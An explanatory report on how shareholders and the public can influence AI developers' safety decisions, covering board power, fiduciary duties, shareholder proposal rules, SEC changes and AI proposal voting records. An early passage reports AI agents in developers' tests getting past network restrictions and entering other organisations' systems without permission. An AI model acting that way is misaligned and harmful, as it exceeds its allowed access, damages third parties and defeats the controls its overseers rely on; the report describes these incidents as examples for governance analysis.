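# How shareholders and the public can register verdicts on AI developers' safety practices

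## Who decides on safety at an AI company, and what outsiders can do about it

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX (through its subsidiary xAI), Anthropic and OpenAI, all of which are business corporations. Their directors and managers decide how much testing a model gets, which risks would hold back its release and when customers can use it. Most of these companies publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a risk threshold, but the same directors and managers write that policy and can change it. Outsiders have a few formal ways to judge these decisions. Shareholders can vote on them, vote again if nothing changes, and in some circumstances sue the directors.

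Events in 2026 are an example of safety conduct that an outsider might judge. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, between May and July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) got past the network restrictions on OpenAI's internal tests and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers had noticed some of the stray traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems without permission.

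### How a corporation divides power

Shareholders, who own the corporation's stock, elect the directors and vote on a few fundamental changes, such as a merger or an amendment to the charter, the founding document that the company files with its state. The directors, acting as a board, have authority over nearly everything else. They appoint the officers (the chief executive and other senior managers), who run the company day to day and delegate work to research, security and product teams. In Delaware, the legal home of five of the seven developers, Section 141(a) of the General Corporation Law requires a corporation's business and affairs to be managed by its board or under the board's direction, unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. Texas and Washington State, the legal homes of the other two, divide power in much the same way.

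Shareholders of a Delaware company have a say in what kinds of stock exist but no right to vote on the budget, as Meta's reorganisation of its stock in October 2026 illustrates. According to Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), the board approved a rewritten charter on 19 October to create a new class of non-voting shares, and recommended it to shareholders, whose consent was also required. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) records that a group of Chan Zuckerberg holding companies with about 56.1% of the votes gave that consent in writing the next day, without a meeting. The board declared the stock dividend that will distribute the new shares on its own authority. Shareholders did not vote on the spending that the new shares are meant to help finance, although Meta had forecast capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion for the year, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting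 shares* (2026).

Corporate statutes do not reserve safety decisions for shareholders, just as they do not reserve the budget. When to start a training run, how long to test the finished model and whether to release it are all choices about what the company makes and how it makes it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of its latest model amid security concerns, the Singapore broadcaster CNA (2026) reported. Corporate law did not require a shareholder vote to cancel the release, nor would it have required one to go ahead.

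A majority of shareholders cannot directly order a release or a pause. They can ask for one through a nonbinding proposal, which the board does not have to follow. They can elect different directors, who might decide differently. They can also vote to add a restriction to the charter, but in Delaware the board has to propose the amendment first, so this is little use against an unwilling board.

The case for leaving safety decisions with the board is partly practical. A large listed company has many shareholders, who change daily and have not read the confidential test results that a release may depend on. Sometimes the company also has to act within hours, for instance to shut down a test that has gone wrong. The case against is that the people who decide are also under pressure to ship. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision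 and stop the action while stopping it still matters. At most laboratories, they write, an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything".

That fairly describes an outside evaluator's position, but it is a little too strong for shareholders as a body, because a voting majority can replace the board and so slowly change who has the power to call a stop. But at several developers the founders hold that majority, and at Anthropic a trust without a financial stake elects most of the directors, so ordinary investors are far from having that influence.

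### What directors owe, and who can take them to court

Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations of people who manage something for others. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before deciding. A director who approved a hazardous test without asking about its safeguards might breach this duty. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith and put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. A director might breach it by approving the test to help a supplier in which he owned shares.

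Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that directors made a decision on an informed basis, in good faith and without a conflict of interest. Unless the person suing can rebut that presumption, judges let the decision stand, usually without asking whether it was wise. A bad outcome from a model release is therefore not enough to show that the directors breached their duty.

When directors breach their duties, the injured party is normally the corporation, so the claim belongs to it. A shareholder can bring the claim on the corporation's behalf in a derivative suit, usually against directors or officers, and any recovery goes to the corporation. For example, if a developer had to compensate an organisation whose systems its AI agents had entered, a shareholder who blamed the directors could sue to make them repay the developer. Because the board ordinarily decides whether the company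 sues, the shareholder must first establish a right to sue without the board's approval, and many suits end at that point.

Shareholders can also sue directly over their own injuries, such as a loss of voting power. A lawsuit can put pressure on a company even when the outcome of the vote was never in doubt. According to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit* (2026), shareholders challenged Meta's new share class in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in corporate disputes, and Meta agreed not to issue the shares before or during the trial, due to begin on 19 April 2027. That dispute is about share structure, and the founder has an obvious personal interest in the outcome. A decision about when to release a model will seldom involve such a visible conflict of interest for a plaintiff to challenge.

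Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects and with a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gives the company's purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's charter is stricter about safety and security decisions, in which the board must consider only the company's mission and not shareholders' interests, as CNA reported. At both companies, the board still makes the decisions. A PBC must report on progress towards its purpose at least every two years, but Delaware does not require an independent audit of whether it has kept to that purpose.

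### Listing and legal form of the main developers

An outsider's options depend a good deal on whether the company's shares trade on a stock exchange and on where it is incorporated. Anyone can buy shares in a listed company, and federal rules require it to send shareholders a proxy statement, the document that sets out what they will vote on. The law of the state of incorporation governs relations among shareholders, directors and officers, wherever the company has its headquarters. Nearly 70% of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, according to KSAT's *Companies moving their legal homes to Texas is good PR* (2026).

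The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Developer | Listed? | State of incorporation | PBC? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet (parent of Google) | Yes, Nasdaq | Delaware | No |
| Meta | Yes, Nasdaq | Delaware | No |
| Microsoft | Yes, Nasdaq | Washington | No |
| Amazon | Yes, Nasdaq | Delaware | No |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Yes, Nasdaq, since 12 June 2026 | Texas | No |
| Anthropic | Yes, Nasdaq, since 19 November 2026 | Delaware | Yes |
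| OpenAI | No | Delaware | Yes |

Some of these entries rest on older documents than others. Meta's comes from its October filing. The states of incorporation for Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon come from Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to June, Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) for the year to June and Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to March. A later move would probably have been noticed, since changing a company's legal home requires approval from both the board and the shareholders, as EIN Presswire's *Is “DExit” real?* explains.

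Two AI developers went public in 2026. *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which had recently merged with xAI, raised that sum in June. SpaceX kept xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary, according to a Reuters report relayed in Teslarati's *SpaceX's xAI merger keeps legal liability and debt at arm's length*, so anyone who wants to vote on how xAI tests its models has to hold SpaceX shares. Anthropic followed in November with a larger offering. OpenAI filed for a listing in June but has postponed its debut from 2026 to the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026).

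SpaceX's entry in the third column matters because Texas law may limit its shareholders' power. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the company as a Texas corporation, and lawyers and analysts cited in CNA's *SpaceX would get enhanced protection from Texas laws, filing says* (2026) expected Texas law to let it ban many lawsuits and restrict many shareholder proposals. A&O Shearman's *Beyond DExit* (2026) reports that a 2025 Texas statute lets companies require a minimum shareholding from anyone who brings a derivative suit, and that in 2026 a federal court upheld such a requirement for the first time, in *Gusinsky v. Reynolds*.

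Delaware's judges have also been willing to let cases go to Texas. The same survey describes a Court of Chancery ruling that dismissed three derivative suits concerning Tesla, which Elon Musk also runs. The court enforced a Tesla bylaw sending such cases to Texas, even though the shareholders had sued before the bylaw existed. An Alphabet shareholder and a SpaceX shareholder with identical complaints about a test that went wrong could have very different prospects.

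### What shareholders, savers and the public can each do

People who hold voting shares, in their own name or through a broker, have the most options. They vote on directors and on any other matters put to a vote in the proxy statement. Those who have held enough stock for long enough can also submit a nonbinding proposal under Rule 14a-8, the federal rule that requires a listed company to print qualifying proposals in its voting materials. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, proposed rescinding the rule in September 2026. After the test incidents, for example, an Alphabet shareholder might use the rule to ask the board to report on how the company isolates its own agents during tests. If the proposal fails, or passes and the board ignores it, shareholders can hold a re-vote, a second vote on the same matter after the company has had time to respond.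 They can also bring a derivative suit if they meet the legal requirements of the company's home state.

Some shares carry fewer of these powers. Meta's planned new class of stock will have no vote, and a class of Anthropic stock held mainly by its business partners has none either. OpenAI's investors have shareholder rights under Delaware law, but Rule 14a-8 does not apply to companies whose shares have never been registered for public trading.

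Many more people have money in AI developers without being shareholders. Someone who saves through a pension plan or an index fund owns a claim on the fund. The fund owns the shares, and its manager normally decides how to vote them. Often the saver did not choose the company. When SpaceX listed, index funds following MSCI's indexes, with $5.79 trillion in assets, had to buy the stock within ten trading days, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). According to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO*, the Anthropic listing will probably affect even American workers who never touch their 401(k) retirement accounts.

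Savers can put pressure on the fund manager or move their money. Some managers also let them choose a voting policy for the shares bought with their savings. Savers generally cannot bring a derivative suit against a developer's directors, because the fund is the shareholder.

Members of the public who own no shares cannot vote or bring a derivative suit, even at a PBC whose stated purpose is to benefit humanity. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a PBC's board for neglecting its public benefit, and they must own at least 2% of the stock or stock worth $2 million. Investors can combine their holdings to reach the threshold, according to CNA. At the offering price, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal, so 2% would have cost about $22 billion. A group of ordinary investors could conceivably meet the $2 million threshold, which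 was about 24,000 shares at $83 each.

The public can still take part in consultations and polls when a developer or someone else chooses to hold them. In September 2026 Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct for its models and opened it to six weeks of public comment, as Rosenbacke and colleagues describe. Commenters on such a draft have no legal means of making the company follow their advice. Organisations that suffer damage themselves, however, can sue in their own name. Hugging Face would not have needed to own OpenAI stock to bring a claim over the intrusion into its systems. But such a claim is about the victim's loss, and a court could decide it without considering whether OpenAI's directors had done their job.

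A member of the public can also become a shareholder. One Anthropic share cost $83 at the offering and carries one vote. Someone who owns a single share can take part in the annual meeting but, under current rules, cannot put a proposal on its agenda.

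## What legal force a nonbinding shareholder vote has

Even if 99% of Alphabet's votes supported a request for a report on how the company isolates its AI agents during tests, the directors could still decline to produce one. Proponents have more legal power before the vote, because Rule 14a-8 can require a company to hold it against its board's wishes.

### From filing to count

The Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) sets out who may file a proposal. A shareholder must have continuously held voting stock worth at least $2,000 for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. These waiting periods are an obstacle at newly listed developers. Someone who first bought Anthropic shares at the listing cannot file before November 2027, and to file then would need about 300 shares, valued at the offering price. A buyer with 25 shares would have to wait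 until November 2029.

A proposal and its supporting statement may not exceed 500 words in total, and each shareholder may file only one per meeting. The company must receive it at least 120 days before the anniversary of the date it sent out last year's proxy statement, which means late December if that statement went out in late April. The shareholder must also offer times to talk with the company and commit to keeping the stock until the meeting. The company has 14 days to point out any mistake the shareholder can fix, and the shareholder then has 14 days to correct it.

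The company may then try to exclude the proposal. Rule 14a-8 allows this on 13 grounds, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026) explains, and the company must show that one of them applies. The ordinary business exclusion is the greatest threat to a safety proposal. It covers tasks so basic to running a company from day to day that shareholders could not practically supervise them, and a company can plausibly argue that test schedules, release dates and security team staffing are such tasks. Since 1976, however, the SEC has accepted that a proposal on a significant policy issue can go to a vote even when it touches on these matters.

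That exception followed a dispute over a shareholder proposal that Dow Chemical stop making napalm, which American forces were using in Vietnam. SEC staff had let Dow omit the proposal. In 1970 a federal appeals court sent the matter back to the SEC for an explanation, and worried that companies could exclude practically any proposal as either too specific or too general. The Supreme Court later vacated the ruling because the case had become moot, but the SEC went on to relax its approach.

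AI proposals have benefited from the exception. In January 2024, SEC staff refused to let Apple and Disney omit requests for reports on their use of AI because they thought the subject went beyond ordinary business. The staff's views tend to change with the administration, though. Under guidance from February 2025, the issue must be significant to the particular company, not only to society. A proposal on model testing should meet that standard more easily at Anthropic than at a retailer that licenses a chatbot.

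A company can exclude even a proposal on an important issue for micromanagement if it goes into too much detail about complex decisions. A request for a report on how Alphabet isolates its agents would probably survive. A proposal that specified the network controls for every test and a minimum of 90 days' testing before any release would be easier to exclude. This encourages proponents to ask for reports and policies, which a board can grant without changing much.

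A company can also exclude a proposal that is not a proper subject for shareholders under the law of the state where it is incorporated, usually because the proposal orders the board to act. It can seek to exclude a proposal by arguing that it has already done most of what the proponent requests. An AI developer with a published safety framework might well make this argument. A company can also exclude a resubmitted proposal that won too little support in earlier years. To exclude a proposal on any ground, the company must notify the SEC and the proponent at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement.

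If the company prints the proposal, the board usually adds a statement recommending a vote against it, which is not subject to the 500-word limit. Most shareholders then vote by proxy, authorising someone else, typically a company officer, to cast their votes as instructed. The result is normally settled by the day of the meeting. The proponent or a representative must still attend and present the proposal. If neither does, and they have no good cause, the company can exclude that proponent's proposals for the next two calendar years.

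Whether a proposal has passed can depend on how the company counts abstentions. Under Delaware's default rule, a proposal needs a majority of the shares present and entitled to vote, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Quoted percentages often leave out abstentions, so a proposal that failed under this rule can appear to have passed.

Many proposals never reach a vote because the proponent withdraws them, often after the company has agreed to do something in return. In 2021, a record year, proponents withdrew 49% of environmental and social proposals. The Congressional Research Service likens these settlements to contracts. A proponent who settles may therefore have a stronger legal claim than one who wins a vote. However, many settlements are private, so other shareholders may never learn what the company agreed to do.

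### Why proposals are phrased as requests

Delaware's Section 141(a) leaves business decisions to the board, so shareholders have no power to make them. The SEC concluded long ago that state law generally forbids proposals that order a company to act. A note to Rule 14a-8 therefore treats a proposal written as a recommendation or request as proper unless the company shows otherwise. By some estimates, about 98% of proposals take this form.

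Tesla's 2025 ballot included a nonbinding
 proposal and a binding one, both responding to a Texas law that lets companies restrict shareholder proposals. In the nonbinding one, as reproduced in As You Sow's *Tesla Inc* (2025), "Shareholders request that the Board seek shareholder approval" before adopting such restrictions. The board could have ignored this request even if it had passed. The binding one, which appears in PRI's *Amend Article X of the Bylaws at Tesla Motors*, would have bound the board by changing the bylaws, the company's internal rules, so that such a restriction lapsed unless holders of two-thirds of the voting power ratified it within a year. Neither passed, but the request came close, with 49.40% of the vote according to PRI's *Seek Shareholder Approval Before Adopting an Amendment to the Bylaws*.

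Shareholders could try to get round Section 141(a) by writing their safety demands into the bylaws, which Delaware law lets them amend without the board's consent. The leading case on how far they can go is *CA v. AFSCME* (2008). A public employees' pension fund had proposed a bylaw requiring the software company CA to repay the campaign costs of shareholders who successfully ran their own candidates for the board. The SEC asked the Delaware Supreme Court whether this was a proper subject for a shareholder vote and whether the bylaw would be lawful.

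The court held that shareholders could propose the bylaw because it concerned the process of electing directors. Bylaws may regulate how a board makes decisions, but not dictate what it decides on a matter of business. The court also held that this bylaw would have been unlawful because it required payment even when the directors' fiduciary duties would lead them to refuse. Ising, Mueller and colleagues conclude in *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World* that some but not all binding bylaw proposals are proper in Delaware.

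On that reasoning, a bylaw banning the release of any model above a set risk score would very probably be invalid, because it would take the decision away from the board. A bylaw requiring directors to read an outside evaluator's report before they vote on a release looks more like a rule of procedure, but even that could be unlawful if waiting for the report would harm the company in an emergency. A careful drafter would let the board waive the requirement whenever its duties required it to, which would leave the bylaw only somewhat stronger than a request.

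### The dispute over whether shareholders may vote on requests

In October 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, questioned whether even nonbinding proposals are a proper subject for a shareholder vote. Rule 14a-8 lets a company exclude any proposal that state law does not recognise as proper business for shareholders. Atkins cited a Delaware lawyer's forthcoming article, which concluded that Delaware law gives shareholders no inherent right to put nonbinding proposals to a vote. He argued that, if so, a company can exclude such proposals unless its charter or bylaws create that right. He expressed "high confidence" that SEC staff would agree with any company that supplied a lawyer's opinion to this effect.

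Critics reply that a request takes nothing away from the board because it binds nobody and doesn't change the charter. Shareholders have always been free to raise the same resolution in person at the meeting. In the critics' view, Rule 14a-8 only determines whether other shareholders can read it in the company's voting materials before they vote. Delaware's statute also allows an annual meeting to deal with "any other proper business", without expressly requiring that the business have legal effect.

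Atkins and his critics disagree about what follows when the statute neither expressly grants a right to make requests nor prohibits them. Atkins thinks the lack of an express right is a reason to exclude requests, while his critics would allow them because they aren't prohibited. The critics seem to have the better argument on Section 141(a), because orders are forbidden on the grounds that they take a decision away from the board, and a request leaves it there. But Ising and colleagues, who advise companies, describe the point as unsettled in Delaware.

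The Congressional Research Service doubts that every company would use Atkins's argument if it prevailed, because some would fear the reaction of activists and proxy advisers. Shareholders might also respond by proposing binding bylaws that give them a right to vote on nonbinding requests.

### What a board may do after losing

A board that loses a nonbinding vote can carry out all or part of the request, promise to study it, or do nothing. It does not have to justify its choice, but anything it says about the matter in the next proxy statement must not be misleading.

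Delaware judges have upheld directors who went against shareholders' wishes when much more was at stake. In 1989 the board of Time Inc. wanted to combine with Warner Communications, while Paramount was offering Time's shareholders $200 a share in cash. The directors restructured the Warner deal so that it no longer needed a shareholder vote. Chancellor William Allen refused to stop them, reasoning that directors need not follow the wishes of a majority of shares when managing the company, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the result. In a 2008 case about the sale of the car-parts maker Lear, Vice Chancellor Leo Strine wrote that directors are not thermometers for registering shareholders' changing sentiments.

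Neither case involved a nonbinding proposal. But if a board may resist shareholders' apparent wishes about who should own the company, it can hardly have a duty to write a safety report just because shareholders asked for one. A court could still intervene if the directors refused for a corrupt reason or in bad faith. Their motive would make the refusal a breach, whether or not shareholders had voted.

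The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires listed companies to hold a nonbinding shareholder vote on executives' pay, known as say on pay, at least every three years. Under the Act, the result does not overrule any decision of the board, change directors' fiduciary duties or create new ones. Tesla held such a vote on Elon Musk's 2025 pay on 3 December 2026. The pay was $158.36 billion, mostly in stock that he has yet to earn, according to Mint's *Tesla sets December vote on Elon Musk's CEO role*. Shareholders approved it, but a rejection would not have cancelled the award.

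Shareholders began testing the clause in 2011, the first year in which most companies held these votes. Investors rejected executive pay at a few dozen companies, and some then brought derivative suits. They typically argued that the directors had promised to tie pay to performance, had raised it after a bad year, and could no longer claim the protection of the business judgment rule once shareholders had voted against the pay. A federal judge in Ohio let one such suit proceed against the directors of Cincinnati Bell, a telephone company where about two-thirds of the votes had gone against the pay package.

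Courts dismissed most of the other suits, including those over the housebuilder Beazer Homes and the bank Umpqua. A lost vote showed that shareholders disliked the decision, but not that the directors had been uninformed, conflicted or acting in bad faith. The Dodd-Frank clause does not cover proposals on AI safety, but that would help a plaintiff little, since no statute gives votes on those proposals legal force.

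### Two votes at Tesla

At Tesla's annual meeting on 6 November 2025, shareholders rejected a proposal asking the board to authorise an investment in xAI, which Elon Musk also ran. Blakely, Carlson and Wagner (2025), in *Tesla shareholders didn't approve of investment in Elon Musk's xAI*, report 1.06 billion votes for, 916.3 million against and more than 473 million abstentions. Support was about 54% excluding abstentions, but the proposal failed because Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against, which reduced support to about 43%. Tesla later made the investment anyway. It did not carry out another proposal that shareholders passed at the same meeting.

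Tesla's board had made no recommendation. Its chair, Robyn Denholm, had sounded doubtful, telling Bloomberg that the two companies were doing fundamentally different things in AI. After the vote, Tesla's general counsel said the board would consider what to do next given the level of support.

In January 2026 Tesla told shareholders that it was investing $2 billion in xAI, according to Storyboard18's *Tesla to invest $2 billion in Elon Musk's xAI*. Tesla cited its plan to build AI into physical products as the reason, and signed an agreement with xAI for evaluating joint projects. Press reports said the investment went ahead despite shareholder opposition. That is accurate about the formal result of the shareholder vote, but it is doubtful that shareholders opposed the investment, because more votes were cast for it than against it.

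Whichever reading was right, the board had the same legal power to invest after the vote as before it. A shareholder challenging the deal in court would have had to base the case on Musk's interest on both sides of it, and the vote count would have been of little help.

The proposal that passed asked Tesla to elect all its directors every year. Only three of the nine seats now come up at each annual meeting, so shareholders need at least two meetings to replace a majority of the board. The proposal won 54% of the votes cast, according to UA.News' *Tesla shareholders vote on re-election of chair Denholm*, which relays a report by the news site Electrek. A year later the board had still not offered shareholders a binding amendment to vote on. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a proxy adviser that recommends to institutional investors how to vote, called this an inadequate response and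 opposed Denholm's re-election.

Tesla replied that such a change needs the support of two-thirds of all outstanding shares, a much higher threshold than a majority of the votes cast. An amendment might fail for that reason, but the board could still have proposed one. Shareholders still re-elected Denholm on 3 December 2026, according to preliminary results in MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage*. They could not repeat their request at that meeting because the ballot contained no shareholder proposals.

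### How the SEC stepped back from exclusion disputes

For decades, a company that wanted to omit a proposal would ask SEC staff for a no-action letter, a statement that the staff would not recommend enforcement if it did so. The letters were not binding, but most companies and proponents treated them as final. In November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop reviewing most requests for the 2026 season, citing limited time and resources after a government shutdown. Any company that claimed a reasonable basis for exclusion could get a letter of no objection without the staff examining its reasons.

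SEC staff had made an exception for the improper-subject ground, so they could still have endorsed Atkins's theory about shareholder requests. Haynes Boone's *SEC Ends Shareholder Proposal No-Action Reviews* (2026) reports that the staff stopped answering companies' no-action requests altogether on 14 August 2026. A company that wants to use his argument now has to rely on its own lawyers and accept the risk of a lawsuit.

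Atkins called the 2026 season a "proof of concept" and said that companies had omitted proposals at broadly the same rate as before, according to Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026). A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) finds that 63.5% of submitted proposals reached a vote, up from 60% the year before.

But shareholders also submitted fewer proposals. A&O Shearman counts 627, down 19%, while another count shows a drop from 951 to about 789. Social proposals, which would include most requests on AI safety, fell from 209 to 141, while governance proposals increased. The firm suggests that proponents may have judged the risk of exclusion too high for many social and environmental topics. If so, the steady omission rate understates the effect of the staff's withdrawal, because it leaves out proposals that people decided not to file. Some of the decline would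 probably have happened anyway, since social and environmental submissions had been falling for several years.

Without a referee for disputes over excluded proposals, more proponents went to court. There had been fewer than 30 such suits in the previous 50 years, according to Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026), and the 2026 season alone brought six. Three settled, two were decided essentially in the companies' favor, and one was decided in the proponent's favor. Mondaq's *Recent Shareholder Proposal Litigation Underscores the Need for Shareholder Proposal Reform* observes that all three decisions depended on the ordinary business exclusion and seemed inconsistent with one another.

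AT&T, for example, had excluded a proposal requesting data on the diversity of its workforce. New York pension funds sued, and the company soon agreed to put the proposal on the ballot. A large pension fund can afford to sue, but someone with $2,000 of stock and a proposal about AI agents usually can't.

### The proposal to rescind Rule 14a-8

On 16 September 2026 the SEC went further and proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. Its *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would leave the role of shareholder proposals to state law and companies' governing documents. The SEC mainly argues that Congress authorized it to regulate how companies and others solicit proxies, but not to decide what shareholders may put to a vote. According to the National Law Review, the SEC answers the objection that the rule dates from 1942 by saying that "agencies may not add to their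 powers by adverse possession". Adverse possession is the doctrine by which someone can acquire land through long occupation.

The SEC also gives policy reasons for the rescission in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026). It believes Rule 14a-8 has made it a judge of state law and held back that law's development. It also cites the rising cost of dealing with proposals, most of which fail to win a majority.

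Opponents argue that Congress told the SEC to regulate the contents of proxy statements, and that a nonbinding vote does not intrude on state law. They can also cite *SEC v. Transamerica* (1947), in which a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's authority to issue the rule and required the company to print certain proposals, even though one of its bylaws effectively let management decide which ones went to a vote. On policy, a low rate of majority votes is weak evidence against a rule meant to let shareholders find out what other shareholders think, and the board can learn something about its investors even from a proposal that gets 20% of the vote.

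Rule 14a-8 remains in force for now. Public comment on the SEC's proposal to rescind it closed on 20 November 2026, and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner expects the all-Republican Commission to approve the proposal, perhaps with adjustments (*SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements*, 2026). On 26 November, A&O Shearman wrote that a final decision was unlikely to affect the 2027 season and that opponents would probably sue. Shareholders of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft should therefore have at least one more season under the existing rule. People who first bought Anthropic stock at its listing may never be able to use the rule, because the SEC could abolish it before they have held their shares for a year.

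### What proponents could still do under state law

Even without Rule 14a-8, shareholders could raise a proposal at the meeting. A company's bylaws usually require advance notice of these floor proposals, and state law may limit their subject. The greater difficulty is that nearly everyone votes by proxy beforehand, so a floor proposal has little chance unless its sponsor pays to prepare a proxy statement and send it to other shareholders.

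A separate federal rule, Rule 14a-4, currently helps sponsors who do this. If a sponsor gives timely notice and sends its materials to holders of enough votes to pass the proposal, the company must either list the proposal on its own proxy card or give up voting on it with the proxies it collects. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of labour unions, and the United Mine Workers used this rule to put five nonbinding proposals to shareholders of Warrior Met Coal. Ising and colleagues recount that the sponsors had to reach holders of at least half the stock, and that the company was then effectively forced to put all five on its card.

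The SEC's plan would also close most of this route. A company could leave the proposal off its proxy card, describe it briefly in the proxy statement and vote against it with the proxies that shareholders return. Shareholders who objected would have to tick a box on the card, according to the National Law Review. Few people read proxy cards closely, so a safety proposal could be defeated by the votes of shareholders who had never considered it.

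Companies could also choose to print proposals under their own rules. Ising and colleagues suggest these rules might include significant ownership requirements, and argue that Rule 14a-8's thresholds are too low for the cost proposals impose on everyone else. If companies follow that advice, the small investors and religious groups that often file social proposals would probably have to partner with larger shareholders.

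A 2025 Texas statute lets eligible companies accept proposals only from shareholders who have held at least $1 million of voting stock, or 3% of it, for six months and who solicit holders of at least 67% of the voting power. It is unsettled whether a company can apply these conditions to a proposal that satisfies Rule 14a-8. Atkins has argued that companies may set procedural standards, while the ruling in *Transamerica* suggests that a bylaw cannot override the federal rule. Rescinding the rule would settle the question in the companies' favour.

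Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment* reports that investor advocates fear a "race to the bottom" as Delaware, Texas and other states decide which shareholder proposals to allow. Investors who can't raise an issue on the ballot may look for another way to press it. Some commenters have told the SEC that rescinding the proposal rule may lead to more shareholder lawsuits, according to Corso (2026), in *SEC Told Axing Proposal Rule Could Spur Shareholder Suits*.

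The Texas law matters most among frontier developers at SpaceX, which adopted the restrictions in its bylaws before it listed. Manesh (2026), in *More Cos. Will Copy SpaceX's Shareholder Proposal Opt-Out*, expects other companies to follow. Musk was due to keep more than half of SpaceX's votes after the listing, according to The Standard's *SpaceX IPO gives Musk sweeping power and curbs shareholder rights*. Any group holding 67% of the votes would therefore include him, so the sponsor of a proposal on how xAI tests its models would have to solicit Musk, who could defeat it alone.

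## How shareholders have voted on AI, and who holds the votes

Shareholders have been voting on AI proposals at the large technology companies for several years, and they have rejected almost every one. At a company like SpaceX, where the founder has more than half the votes, a proposal can receive a low total even with considerable support from other investors.

### The record so far

The earliest requests concerned particular products. *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals* (Cavé, Hearon and O'Brien, 2024), a review written for the advisory firm FTI Consulting, traces them to 2019, when an investor asked Amazon to report on the human rights risks of its facial recognition technology. In 2022 shareholders asked Alphabet to disclose more about its algorithms and Meta to report on the effects of targeted advertising. The review covers 23 AI proposals that shareholders filed at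 US companies between January 2023 and June 2024. Twenty went to a vote, and none passed. Proponents withdrew the other three, at Comcast, Disney and UnitedHealth, after the companies promised to disclose more, so the voting record leaves out some of the requests that companies were most willing to grant.

Proposals have since become more common. In 2026 the number of AI-related proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reached double figures for the first time, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser and the main competitor of ISS. The table's figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Cavé and colleagues, and the later ones come from Glass Lewis.

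| Year | Company | Request | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Microsoft | Report on AI-generated misinformation | Below 50% |
| 2024 | Apple | Report on AI use and ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
| 2024 | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta | Various reports on specific AI risks | 10% to 20% |
| 2025 | Amazon | Report on data centres and climate targets | 20.1% |
| 2025 | Alphabet | Report on the sourcing of AI training data | 12.4% |
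| 2025 | Meta | Report on the sourcing of AI training data | 9.9% |
| 2026 | Amazon | Report on data centres and climate targets | 18.4% |
| 2026 | Alphabet | Report on the sourcing of AI training data | 12.3% |
| 2026 | Meta | Report on the sourcing of AI training data | 10.2% |
| 2026 | Alphabet | Report on data centres and climate targets | 7.4% |
| 2026 | Meta | Report on data centres and climate targets | 6.9% |
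| 2026 | Alphabet | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% |
| 2026 | Amazon | Create a worker-oriented advisory council on AI | 0.001% |

The last figure is so low that it may be an error, or the proposal may have come from the floor of the meeting, where investors who had already voted by proxy could not support it.

A similar request at Netflix won 43.3% in 2024, more than Apple's, and one at Warner Bros. Discovery passed 20%. The AFL-CIO filed all three, asking broadly how each company used AI. The votes came soon after strikes by actors and writers had made the technology a contested issue in the entertainment business.

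Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, by Glass Lewis's count. The 2024 average is hard to reconcile with the FTI review, which found only three AI proposals with more than 20% support that season, none of them at these companies. Glass Lewis may have counted a different set of proposals as related to AI.

The decline from 2025 to 2026 probably reflects changes in what was on the ballot more than investors changing their minds. Three requests in the table came up in both years, and support for them barely changed. It fell from 20.1% to 18.4% at Amazon and from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet, and rose from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta. The newer proposals received less support, which lowered the average. *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*, Hong's review for ISS, likewise finds that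 support for AI proposals declined less than support for environmental and social proposals overall, except for a small number of AI proposals on environmental subjects.

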